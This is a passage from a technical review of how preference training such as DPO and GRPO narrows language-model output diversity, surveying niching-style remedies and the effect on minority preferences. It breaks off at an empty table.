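Even that pull is weak at common values of β. Suppose two valid answers start with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and each appears only in pairs with an invalid answer. If each answer has its own logit, the training data push the common answer up four times as hard as the rare one, because it is the preferred response four times as often. Now suppose the ratio of their probabilities has grown from 4 to 1 to 40 to 1. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss reduces the push per pair on the common answer by at most about 20% relative to the rare one. Offline, the pairs stay the same, so the total push on the common answer is still more than three times as strong. Online, the common answer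 now appears 40 times as often, so the total push on it is more than 30 times as strong.

Online DPO could therefore narrow a model much faster than offline DPO on a task like this one, even with the same number of updates. This calculation treats answers as separate entries in a table, unlike a real model, but it fits the direction of the persona results. The calculation also depends on how the experimenters built the pairs. They never paired two valid personas in ordinary DPO, so no label recorded that two names were equally good. Comparisons with such labels would keep the ratio from changing, and the theorem on weighted losses assumes they are included.

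In the Olmo 3 data, the preferred and dispreferred responses also differ in quality, and often in style. DPO can therefore shift probability toward the style of the preferred responses and away from other correct answers. The theory doesn't capture this effect because it gives every correct answer the same reward and treats each one as a separate item on a short list.

### Comparing the studies

The last column of the table shows whether a study separates on-policy emphasis from other possible causes of a change in diversity.

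| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | Effect on diversity | Isolates on-policy emphasis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning or RLHF | Tasks and measures | Lower after RLHF in summarization; little difference in instruction following | No, the training objective also changed |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, DPO on personas | Stored or fresh answers | Starting model, prompt, loss | Much lower with fresh answers | Partly; online DPO had eight times as many updates |
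| Lanchantin and colleagues, fine-tuning on personas | Stored or fresh answers | Starting model, prompt, loss | Almost the same | Mostly; 500 and 400 updates |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, chat and mathematics | How often the generator received new weights | Starting model, prompts, source of reward | Entropy fell with fresh responses, especially on mathematics | Not for diversity, because the offline entropy is not comparable |
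| Karouzos and colleagues | Training stage and data | Base model, tasks, sampling settings | Largest losses with off-policy data; small average changes in reinforcement learning | No, data, objective and quality also differed |
| Skobelev and colleagues | Amount of human data | Starting models, type of training | Moved toward human diversity from both sides | No, all the training was supervised |
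| Sha and colleagues | One best move or all of them | Positions, number of examples | Lower with one move | No, all the training was supervised |
| *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* | Feedback from a reward or from the model itself | Sampling from the current policy | Lower with the model's own feedback | No, both methods were on-policy |
| *What pass@k Cannot Measure* | GRPO or rejection fine-tuning | Problems and measures | Lower with GRPO, higher with rejection fine-tuning | No, both methods used the model's own answers |

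## Niching methods adapted to preference training

Ordinary preference training scores each response by itself, so a good answer earns the same reward whether the policy gives it rarely or nearly every time. Niching changes this in evolutionary algorithms by limiting competition between unlike candidates, and several recent methods for training language models work similarly. Most of their inventors started from reinforcement learning or data selection and do not call their methods niching. The exception is EvoPref, which uses an evolutionary algorithm.

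### Dividing the reward by an answer's frequency

Inverse probability scaling, the method proposed in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, is the closest counterpart of fitness sharing. It samples a group of $G$ answers, finds the share $\hat p(y)$ of the group that gave each answer $y$, and divides the reward by that share:

$$\tilde r(y)=\frac{r(y)}{\max\{\hat p(y),\,\varepsilon\}}$$

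The floor $\varepsilon$ keeps a single rare answer from earning a very large reward. GRPO then runs as usual on the new rewards. When the floor does not apply, each reward is $G$ times what fitness sharing would give with a niche so small that only identical answers share their reward. The paper cites no work on niching, so the rule seems to have been developed independently.

The division removes the advantage that ordinary policy gradients give to common answers. With exact probabilities, the logit of answer $i$ changes at the rate

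$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=p_i\left(\frac{r_i}{p_i}-\sum_k r_k\right)=r_i-p_i\sum_k r_k$$

Training reaches equilibrium when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. Two answers with rewards of 1 and 0.8 end up with probabilities of 56% and 44%, the same split that fitness sharing produced between two peaks of those heights.

The paper also argues that collapse is inevitable without such a correction, even when all rewards are equal. This claim is too strong, because GRPO stops changing the policy once every remaining answer earns the same reward.

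The main test used HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each problem has a known, finite set of valid answers. The table shows the share of valid answers that each trained model found with the same number of samples.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit some data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules that fit genetic observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

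These gains are large, but the method is sensitive to its settings. On the causal task, groups of four answers gave 17.6%, hardly better than plain GRPO. Larger groups gave results from 26% to 44% without a clear pattern, and the 43.9% in the table is the best result from the fifteen settings tried. The best setting used groups of 16 and a floor of 0.2. With that floor, an answer that appears once and an answer that appears three times both have their reward multiplied by five, and the correction lowers the multiplier only for answers that make up more than a fifth of the group.

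In a smaller experiment, on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, 35 paths led to one destination and 7 to the other. A policy trained with GRPO ended up going almost only to the first. With inverse probability scaling, the policy reached both about equally often but still settled on a few of the paths to each, because the method counted destinations rather than paths.

### Cancelling the reference model's preferences

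MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), from GX-Chen and colleagues, adds a bonus for rarity instead of dividing the reward. It starts from a batch of responses sampled from the policy and a threshold for what counts as good. Among the good responses, it picks the one that the reference model finds most likely and calls it the anchor, $z$. Each good response $y$ then receives

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

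Responses below the threshold keep their own reward, and training continues as before. GX-Chen and colleagues derived the bonus from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which a response's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}$. The bonus makes this product the same for every good response, so the best policy gives them equal probability.

Unlike fitness sharing, MARA bases its bonus on how common a response was in the reference model rather than how crowded the current policy is. It also differs in ignoring quality differences above the threshold, so its end point is closer to that of clearing, which ideally fills all peaks evenly.

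Suppose the policy and the reference model both give answer A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. The three answers are equally good, each with a reward of 1, and $\beta=0.1$.

| Answer | Starting share | Reward with inverse probability scaling | Reward with MARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| B | 20% | 5.00 | 1.13 |
| C | 10% | 10.00 | 1.19 |

Plain GRPO would leave the three shares unchanged, apart from chance variation. Both corrections eventually bring each answer to a one-third share, but at very different speeds if nothing rescales the rewards. With inverse probability scaling, one gradient step of size 0.5 on the logits moves the shares to 51%, 31% and 18%. The same step with MARA moves them only to 69.5%, 20.3% and 10.2%.

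MARA's pull toward equality is weak because $\beta$ sets its strength. Adding the bonus to the replicator equation with a KL penalty leaves

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_a}{p_b}=-\beta\log\frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

for any two good answers. At $\beta=0.001$, a common setting, the bonus for C is only 0.002. Chance in sampling could easily outweigh that. This might be why many MARA runs in the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2 came close to an even split, but not all of them.

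On open-ended questions, the gains were smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on user prompts with a reward model. With the reinforcement learning method RLOO alone, the model gave an average of 3.9 functionally distinct answers per test prompt. Adding MARA raised this to 4.1 with a reverse KL penalty and 4.6 with a forward one. Lexical diversity also rose, but embedding diversity stayed at about 0.19, below the model's 0.22 before training.

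Researchers have also added both methods to REINVENT, a reinforcement learning program that trains a language model to propose drug molecules. On one task, with the stricter of two quality thresholds, inverse probability scaling raised the number of different good molecules from 418 to 1,580. But in GX-Chen and colleagues' tests on a task with the same name and threshold, unmodified REINVENT found 1,614, and MARA raised this to 1,796. The results differ more on a second task, where REINVENT found about one good molecule in 5,000 evaluations in the first paper but needed only about 1,400 evaluations to find a hundred in the second. The set-ups may differ, but much of the apparent gain from inverse probability scaling could come from a weak baseline.

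### Penalizing similar answers

Counting identical answers works when the answers are numbers or graphs, but two essays are almost never identical. So in a group of sixteen different essays, inverse probability scaling multiplies every reward by the same factor, even if fifteen of the essays make the same argument.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar propose a penalty that takes similarity into account. A function $k(a,b)$, called a kernel, measures how alike two answers are, and a correct answer $a$ receives the score

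$$F(a)=r(a)-2c\sum_{b}k(a,b)\,p_b$$

where the sum runs over correct answers and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum measures how crowded the policy is around $a$. Fitness sharing divides the score by a sum of the same kind, while this method subtracts it. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar borrow the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, but they derive the penalty from a training objective and cite no work on fitness sharing.

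Suppose that in the earlier example A and B are two wordings of one idea, with a similarity of 1, and C is a different idea, with a similarity of 0 to both. With $c=0.25$, A and B each score 0.55 and C scores 0.95, so C's share grows. Under the replicator equation, the shares stop changing when each idea has half the probability. A and B keep their ratio of 7 to 2, so the final shares are 39% for A, 11% for B and 50% for C. A method that treated all three responses as different ideas would give each a third, leaving the first idea with two-thirds of the total.

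The penalty applies only among correct answers. Otherwise, the model could lower its penalty by being wrong in new ways. It can still help wrong answers indirectly, because it reduces the reward for being right. With an entropy bonus of weight $\varepsilon$ and an average similarity of $s$ around a correct answer, the final ratio between a wrong answer and that correct one is about

$$\frac{p_{\text{wrong}}}{p_{\text{right}}}\approx\exp\left(-\frac{1-2cs}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

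With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $s=0.5$ and $c=0.25$, each wrong answer is about 1/1,800 as likely as the right one, compared with 1/22,000 without the penalty. At $c=1$, the penalty would cancel the reward for correctness.

Computing the penalty requires comparing every pair of responses in a batch, which is practical for ordinary batch sizes. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar prove that training with a suitable kernel and some entropy converges to a single policy that gives every answer some probability. Most of those probabilities could still be tiny, so this alone does not guarantee useful variety. They predict that correct answers will be more diverse in meaning, but leave this for others to test.

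### Preferring the rare answer

Diverse preference optimization (DivPO), from Lanchantin and colleagues, changes which responses form a preference pair but keeps the reward the same. It samples a pool of responses, scores them with a reward model, and takes one group from the top of the score range and another from the bottom. A threshold $\rho$ sets how far each group extends into the range. DivPO then picks the most unusual response in the top group as the preferred response and the most typical one in the bottom group as the dispreferred response, and trains on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss.

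In DivPO, an "unusual" response can be one that is unlikely under the model, made up of rare words, or chosen by another language model acting as a judge. The rule resembles novelty search with a minimum standard of quality. Lanchantin and colleagues cite an evolutionary algorithm as related work but do not derive DivPO from one.

When all the good answers have the same reward, as in the persona task, both groups contain every valid answer. In the example with A, B and C, DivPO would therefore prefer C to A whenever the pool contains both, and B would rarely appear in a pair. In offline training, C can overtake A because the stored label never changes. In online training, the preference reverses once C becomes the more common answer, which is how niching corrects itself. The persona results partly fit this reasoning. With word frequency as the criterion, average diversity was 54.1% online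 and 45.0% offline, but with model probability the two were close, at 46.3% and 45.7%.

Online DPO scored 8.5% on the same measure. The paper's abstract gives DivPO's gain as 45.6%, but that is the difference in percentage points, and diversity rose more than sixfold. Across nearly 10,000 valid personas, the best version of DivPO used about 5,190 different first names, more than four times as many as online DPO.

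When listing five words for a story, the model trained with DivPO at $\rho=30\%$ produced 74.6% more distinct words than the DPO model, but its average reward was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", sixteen lists from the DPO model included "witness" eleven times, while no word appeared more than five times in the DivPO model's lists. Both sets had the same average reward. Lanchantin and colleagues then had the original Llama model write a paragraph from each list. The paragraphs based on DivPO's lists contained 15% more distinct words per title than those based on DPO's, and their reward was about 2% lower.

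These story measures all count words or word patterns, which favors methods that select for unusual wording. Model probability, the best-performing criterion, increased the number of different words by 35% over the starting model. The language model judge, the only criterion that might detect a new idea expressed in ordinary words, increased it by 2%.

A later comparison, *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026), found no benefit from DivPO. Samuel and colleagues trained three models with their own offline version of DivPO and counted how many of ten answers to a prompt were functionally different. The count changed by 0%, −6% and −4%. They were testing DivPO as a rival to their own method, and they trained on general prompts, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues trained for one specific task. But the count of functionally different answers is harder to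 raise by rewording alone.

### Bringing in outside candidates

A method that chooses only among the policy's latest samples cannot preserve an answer that no longer appears in them, so one remedy is to keep old samples. Qin, Liu and Liu (*DIVE*, 2025) trained Mistral 7B on mathematics for six rounds of DPO, using each round's model to generate solutions for the next. DIVE adds the solutions from every earlier round to the pool of candidates, much as an evolutionary algorithm might keep an archive. It then selects solutions from the pool one at a time, each time adding the one that most increases the diversity of the selected set. Qin and colleagues describe the problem as model collapse from self-generated data and do not present the pool as an archive.

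The pool and the selection rule were tested separately. The table gives the mean embedding distance among correct answers when the model wrote fifty solutions per question in each round.

| Source of solutions | Selection | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round | Ordinary | 0.106 | 0.228 |
| All rounds | Ordinary | 0.118 | 0.247 |
| Latest round | For variety | 0.145 | 0.264 |
| All rounds | For variety | 0.152 | 0.273 |

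Most of the gain comes from selecting for variety. The larger pool helps a little here, but with ten solutions per question it slightly lowered diversity on MATH, from 0.247 to 0.242. The pool is relevant to on-policy emphasis because it replaces some of the current policy's samples with older ones. However, this is a weak test because even the ordinary version kept training on preference pairs from earlier rounds, so none of the versions was fully on-policy.

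Despite the added variety, the chance that at least one of fifty answers to a MATH problem was correct fell from 60.6% to 58.6% with both changes, while first-attempt accuracy rose from 18.6% to 19.4%. Selecting for variety without a filter had hurt accuracy, which Qin and colleagues attribute to strange, low-quality solutions. DIVE therefore discards extreme outliers before selecting for variety.

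Earlier rounds of the same model may never have produced the missing answers, so ReDiPO, a method by Samuel and colleagues, also takes samples from the base model, the version before instruction tuning. It samples sixteen responses from the base model and sixteen from the instruction-tuned one. Base models often ramble or fail to follow the instruction, so the tuned model rewrites each base response in its own style while keeping the topic and the answer. Filters then remove unsafe and low-reward responses.

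To build pairs, ReDiPO compares only responses with similar rewards. Within each pair, it prefers the response that is further from its nearest neighbor in the pool:

$$D(y_i)=1-\max_{j\neq i}\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_j)$$

The method keeps the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps in $D$ and trains the tuned model on them with ordinary DPO. Measuring the distance to the nearest neighbor resembles niching, and the base responses act as immigrants, though Samuel and colleagues make neither comparison. The table shows how many of ten answers were functionally different on NoveltyBench, a set of prompts that allow many good answers.

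| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | DivPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

When asked ten times to name a combat sport, Llama trained with ordinary DPO always answered boxing. After ReDiPO, it also named wrestling, judo, karate and Brazilian jiu-jitsu. The trained models mostly kept their other abilities, but Llama's accuracy on IFEval fell from 74% to 68%, and Qwen's score for conversation quality fell from 7.5 to 7.0 out of 10. Each result comes from a single run.

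Adding outside candidates alone also had little effect here. When Samuel and colleagues formed the OLMo pairs at random from the same mixed pool, the model gave 5.8 different answers, barely more than before training. With the full selection rule but without rewriting, it gave 6.6. They do not report a version that selects for variety using only the tuned model's own responses, so it is unclear how much the base model contributes.

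The rewriting step may keep some benefits of on-policy data without its narrowness. A rewritten response expresses an answer that the tuned model seldom gives, but in wording that it would probably use. Training can then favor the unusual answer without teaching an unfamiliar style. This only works if the rewrite keeps the answer. One of the researchers checked thirty rewrites per model and judged that they kept the topic at least partly in 93% of cases for OLMo, 87% for Llama and 70% for Qwen.

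For agents that act in several steps, the missing candidates can be different actions. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, return to a decision in the middle of a successful attempt, ask a much larger model for other actions, and play each one out to see whether it succeeds. Their loss then pairs successful actions with each other and gives each pair a target ratio. The targets come from raising the reference model's probabilities to a power $\alpha$ and rescaling them to add up to one:

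$$q_i\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i)^{\alpha}$$

With the default of $\alpha=0.5$, answers that start at 70%, 20% and 10% have targets of 52%, 28% and 20%. Unlike DivPO's loss, this loss stops shifting an answer's probability once it reaches the target, so the rare answer cannot overshoot.

On navigation, puzzle and shopping tasks, this method combined success and variety better than the others compared, including two adaptations of DivPO. When Ko and colleagues also added the new branches to the training data for ordinary DPO, its success rate rose by 8 percentage points on one task and 16 on another, but the effect on the variety of successful strategies was mixed on the first task. As in the other two studies, more alternatives in the data improved the agent without reliably making it more varied.

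### Keeping a population of models

EvoPref, from Guo and colleagues, maintains variety across a collection of models instead of within one policy. The models share a frozen Mistral 7B and differ in their adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. A population of 32 adapters evolves for 50 generations. In each generation, every adapted model answers the same 256 prompts and receives separate scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

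NSGA-II, which favors uncrowded trade-offs, selects the parents. Mutation adds random noise to an adapter's weights, and crossover, used 30% of the time, averages two adapters. A separate archive divides each score into ten intervals, creating 1,000 cells, and keeps at most one adapter per cell. Guo and colleagues describe the method as evolution and cite the proof that selection by dominance alone can fail.

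The table compares EvoPref with DPO, ORPO (a gradient-based method that uses no reference model) and two simpler searches. All methods had the same computing budget, and the figures are medians of 30 runs.

| Method | Preference coverage | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 67.1% | 23.3% |
| Random search | 68.8% | not given |
| ORPO | 70.0% | 20.6% |
| CMA-ES (evolution with a single combined score) | 72.5% | 18.1% |
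| EvoPref | 82.5% | 11.0% |

Removing the archive lowered EvoPref's coverage to 71.2%, and removing the preference for uncrowded trade-offs lowered it to 70.0%. The niching parts therefore account for most of this system's gain.

The gain in preference coverage may not be a gain in response diversity. Coverage is the share of 50 prompt clusters on which accuracy exceeds 60%. A model that always gave the same correct answer to each prompt would have full coverage and no response diversity. Random search also beat DPO on coverage, so either coverage is a poor measure of preference training or the DPO baseline was weak. The collapse rate, the share of prompts whose responses are more than 90% alike in template, is closer to a measure of diversity in the usual sense.

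The comparison is also uneven because DPO and ORPO each produce one model, while an EvoPref run produces an archive of about 187 adapters. Responses from many adapters can vary even if each adapter always gives the same response to a given prompt. A fairer baseline would combine several DPO models trained on different data or with different reward models.

The theory offered for EvoPref doesn't support the result either. Guo and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected share of behaviors that the archive covers:

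$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{\mu T}{g^m c}\right)$$

Here $\mu=32$ is the population size, $T=50$ is the number of generations, $g^m=1{,}000$ is the number of cells, and $c\approx4$ is the average number of cells per behavior. The paper states that the formula gives about 0.80, close to the measured coverage. But with these values it gives $1-e^{-0.4}$, or about 0.33, and it would need $c\approx1$ to reach 0.80. The formula also implies that behaviors occupying more cells are harder to find, when they should be easier.

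The description of the archive has a similar problem. Guo and colleagues report that 34% of its adapters, or about 64, have helpfulness above 0.82 and harmlessness between 0.75 and 0.85, but only 40 cells fall in that range, and each can hold only one adapter.

Evolutionary search can also optimize prompts while the model stays fixed. In *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) evolved prompts by deleting words from them, often until the result looked like gibberish. Greedy searches that tried deletions in different orders ended with prompts of very different quality, which suggests that the problem has many local optima. With 1,000 prompts per method, evolutionary search found more high-scoring prompts than random search. This supports keeping a population when greedy search gets stuck, but the study measured task accuracy, not the diversity of a model's responses.

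### The choice of similarity measure

Each method needs some way to decide which responses are alike or unusual, and that choice determines what kind of variety it protects.

| Method | How it judges similarity or rarity | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability scaling | Same final answer | Different methods that lead to one answer |
| MARA | Probability of the exact response under the reference model | Two responses that are paraphrases |
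| DivPO | Probability, word frequency or a judge | With the first two, a new idea in common words |
| ReDiPO | Distance between embeddings | Opposite positions on one topic |
| EvoPref | Scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty | Different styles or opinions with equal scores |

EvoPref's archive defines its cells by quality scores, whereas MAP-Elites defines them by other features. Two adapters with opposite political leanings but equal scores would therefore compete for the same cell.

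Some methods avoid the choice by maximizing entropy. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, look for the policy with the highest entropy among those that match RLHF's average reward. This policy gives each response $y$ a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r(y)}$, where $\lambda$ is a constant, so equally rewarded responses become equally likely regardless of how common they were before training. In their offline tests, diversity was higher than with RLHF for all four models. But entropy counts every string separately, so an idea with more good wordings gets more probability. Longer answers usually have more possible wordings, so a fully trained policy of this kind might also favor them. The same applies to MARA.

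Even a good measure of wording or topic can miss how a text is structured. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper at a 2026 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that stories' emotional arcs and openings became more uniform even after training designed to preserve diversity. Its preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward.

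This could happen under any method that selects first for reward and then for variety. If a reward model slightly prefers stories that begin with a description of the weather, the highest-rated candidates will mostly begin that way. DivPO would then choose the one with the rarest words, which probably still begins with the weather. A kernel that compared openings would help, but someone would have to notice the problem before knowing to use one.

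### Rewarding errors in the reward model

A rare answer with a high score may be a neglected good answer or a bad one that the reward model overrates. Methods that favor rare answers make both kinds more likely. MARA is especially vulnerable to this problem because it offsets the KL penalty for answers above its reward threshold, and that penalty partly exists to keep the policy near responses that the reward model can judge. If the reference model gives a nonsense answer a probability of one in a billion but the reward model scores it above the threshold, MARA's ideal policy would make it as likely as the best answer. The risk is lower for checkable tasks such as mathematics than for stories or advice, where a learned model supplies the reward.

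Inverse probability scaling has a related weakness when bad answers earn small positive rewards. It converges to probabilities proportional to reward, so with one excellent answer with a reward of 1 and a hundred poor ones with rewards of 0.1, the poor answers would end up with 91% of the probability. Fitness sharing can have the same problem when there are many low peaks. Counting rewards below a threshold as zero would prevent this, but the developer has to know where to set the threshold.

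ReDiPO compares only responses of similar measured quality. Samuel and colleagues compared it on Qwen3-4B with DDPO, which gives a pair more weight when its preferred response is unusual and was trained here on stories written by people. DDPO gave 6.8 different answers out of ten, compared with 5.9 for ReDiPO, but it complied with 30% of harmful requests, compared with 8% for ReDiPO and 4% for the model before either kind of training. The two methods used different training responses as well as different rules, so the human-written stories may partly explain DDPO's higher compliance. ReDiPO's safeguard also depends on the same kind of reward model, so a bad answer that the reward model overrates can still pass the filter and then win its pair because it is unusual.

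## What happens to minority preferences

When people disagree about which answer is better, a model whose responses become less varied can stop giving the answer that a minority prefers. Whether this harms the minority depends on how a model should serve people with different values, and some ways of doing so don't require varied answers to the same prompt.

### Three forms of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems reflect or serve people with differing values rather than a single average. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms. An Overton pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question, and is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions a society considers acceptable. A steerable model faithfully takes a particular perspective, such as that of a culture or a school of thought, when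 asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

| Form | Asked whether a town should close its high street to cars, the model | Needs varied answers to the same prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | sets out the case for each reasonable position | No, one complete answer is enough |
| Steerable | argues as a shopkeeper or a cyclist would, on request | No, but its answers must change with the request |
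| Distributional | says yes in 60% of samples if 60% of residents do | Yes |

A model that always answered a question with the same full overview of opinion would have no response diversity, but it would leave out nobody's view. The coding scheme in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) can record this because it classifies answers to a yes-or-no question as yes, no, both or other. If a model goes from 60% yes and 40% no to 100% both, its answers have become uniform without becoming one-sided. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites the view that ordinary alignment may be compatible with Overton pluralism, since long answers typically include a few perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to include multiple perspectives deliberately.

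Training does seem to reduce distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared pretrained models with their finished versions on multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys. For Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, the distance between the model's answers and those of Americans rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 means identical distributions. On the same scale, American and Japanese respondents were 0.26 apart. The distance rose for every other model they tested on these surveys, though only slightly for GPT-3. But these comparisons cover all the training after pretraining, and in Olmo 3 much of the diversity loss came before preference training began.

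### How a 60% majority gets 98% of the answers

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives each answer half the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this split corresponds to a reward gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The best policy under a KL penalty divides the gap by $\beta$, which raises the odds to the power $1/\beta$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

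The table shows how often the best policy gives answer A when the reference model is equally likely to give either answer. At $\beta=0.1$ the odds are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives answer A 98.3% of the time. It gives answer A 60% of the time only at $\beta=1$. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the general result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* and note that developers typically choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1.

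| Raters who prefer A | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

The labels cannot show whether the public is divided or indifferent. A 60% preference for A could mean that 40% of raters find A offensive, or that every rater finds the answers about equal and picks A six times out of ten. Both cases produce the same reward gap and the same policy. Losing B does little harm in the second case, but in the first the model almost never gives the answer that 40% of people want.

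On-policy emphasis does not cause this loss. Preferences between only two answers always fit the Bradley–Terry model, so DPO has the same solution regardless of where the responses came from.

### Training a model to match preferences

Setting $\beta=1$ matches the raters' preferences in this example only because the reference model gives both responses equally often. If 60% of raters prefer A, the trained policy gives A 93% of the time when the reference model gives it 90% of the time, but only 14% of the time when the reference model gives it 10% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the reference model gives one of two responses almost all of their combined probability and the trained model does the same, largely regardless of what raters prefer.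 This can happen even at $\beta=1$, and it can suppress the majority's choice as easily as the minority's.

Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses with two small models and found that the reference model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suggest that differences in length may be the cause. If a 100-token response and a 200-token response both average a log-probability of −0.5 per token, the shorter one is $e^{50}$ times as likely, even if both express the same opinion. Lopsided probabilities for exact texts are therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped expressing a view.

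Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with the negative logarithm of the policy's own probability:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)-\log\pi(y)\big]$$

The average of $-\log\pi(y)$ is the policy's entropy, so this objective rewards both high scores and variety. Its solution makes each response's probability proportional to $e^{r}$, which gives A a probability of exactly 60% regardless of the reference model. Xiao and colleagues prove that the only other regularizers that match preferences in this way are ones that add terms with no effect on the solution.

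But the reference model also keeps the text readable. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. Even if each nonsense text has a tiny probability, together they can be more likely than all the sensible texts combined. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B without the reference model, its perplexity, which is low for fluent text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF.

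The new term therefore applies only to responses to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, and an ordinary KL penalty applies to the rest. Compared with standard RLHF, this method reduced the divergence between the model's preferences within pairs of responses and those of the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Llama's responses also became more than twice as long. Because these tests use the reward model as the target, the results represent people's preferences only as well as the reward model does.

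Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but reduce its influence. The KL penalty combines a bonus for entropy with a penalty on responses that the reference model finds unlikely, and $\beta$ sets the strength of both. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy bonus its own coefficient, $\alpha$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

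$H(\pi)$ is the entropy, and $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the average of $-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the policy's responses. When $\alpha=\beta$, the objective is standard RLHF. At $\alpha=1$, the solution reproduces the raters' split except for some remaining influence from the reference model. The table shows how often each method's ideal policy gives answer A when 60% of raters prefer it.

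| Method | Reference gives A 10% | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 86% | 98% | 99.8% |
| DPO, $\beta=1$ | 14% | 60% | 93% |
| Xiao and colleagues' unrestricted objective | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Soft Preference Learning, $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.1$ | 55% | 60% | 65% |

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with a DPO-style version of Soft Preference Learning. It gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than raising DPO's sampling temperature in all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. In six of those pairings, it also beat every other sampling method they tried. On hard grade-school math problems, it outperformed DPO by 10% when each model had 128 attempts, though DPO did better on easier problems. It also made the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions more accurate.

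These gains came mostly from settings well short of proportional representation. Slocum and colleagues found that the method worked best with $\alpha$ between $\beta$ and 1. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.2$, a setting they illustrate with short stories, a 60% majority would still get 88% of the answers. Quality declined at high $\alpha$, which they suggest may be due to noisy labels. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset they used for the chat experiments, and favoring the majority cancels some of the random errors.

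Like other methods that reward entropy, both match preferences between individual texts rather than between positions. If the majority position is preferred 60% of the time but has only two good wordings, while the minority position has six, a policy proportional to $e^{r}$ gives the majority position only a third of the probability.

### How the choice of comparisons affects the winner

With three or more answers, on-policy emphasis can change whose preferences prevail. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) divides raters into types, each with its own rewards. Even if every type follows the Bradley–Terry model, the combined population generally does not. The researchers argue that a single policy for everyone should maximize the average reward across raters. They show that DPO, even with unlimited data, instead favors answers according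 to their Borda count, which is an answer's chance of beating a random alternative from the dataset. The result therefore depends on which alternatives the dataset contains.

In one of their examples, two equally large groups disagree about two answers, and a third answer makes up 2% of the responses in the dataset. Raising that share to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the first two. They are almost tied in this example, so the reversal itself is small, but the effect can be much larger. Consider an invented case in which two-thirds of raters mildly prefer B to A, while the other third strongly prefers A:

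| Answer | Reward for two-thirds of raters | Reward for one-third | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
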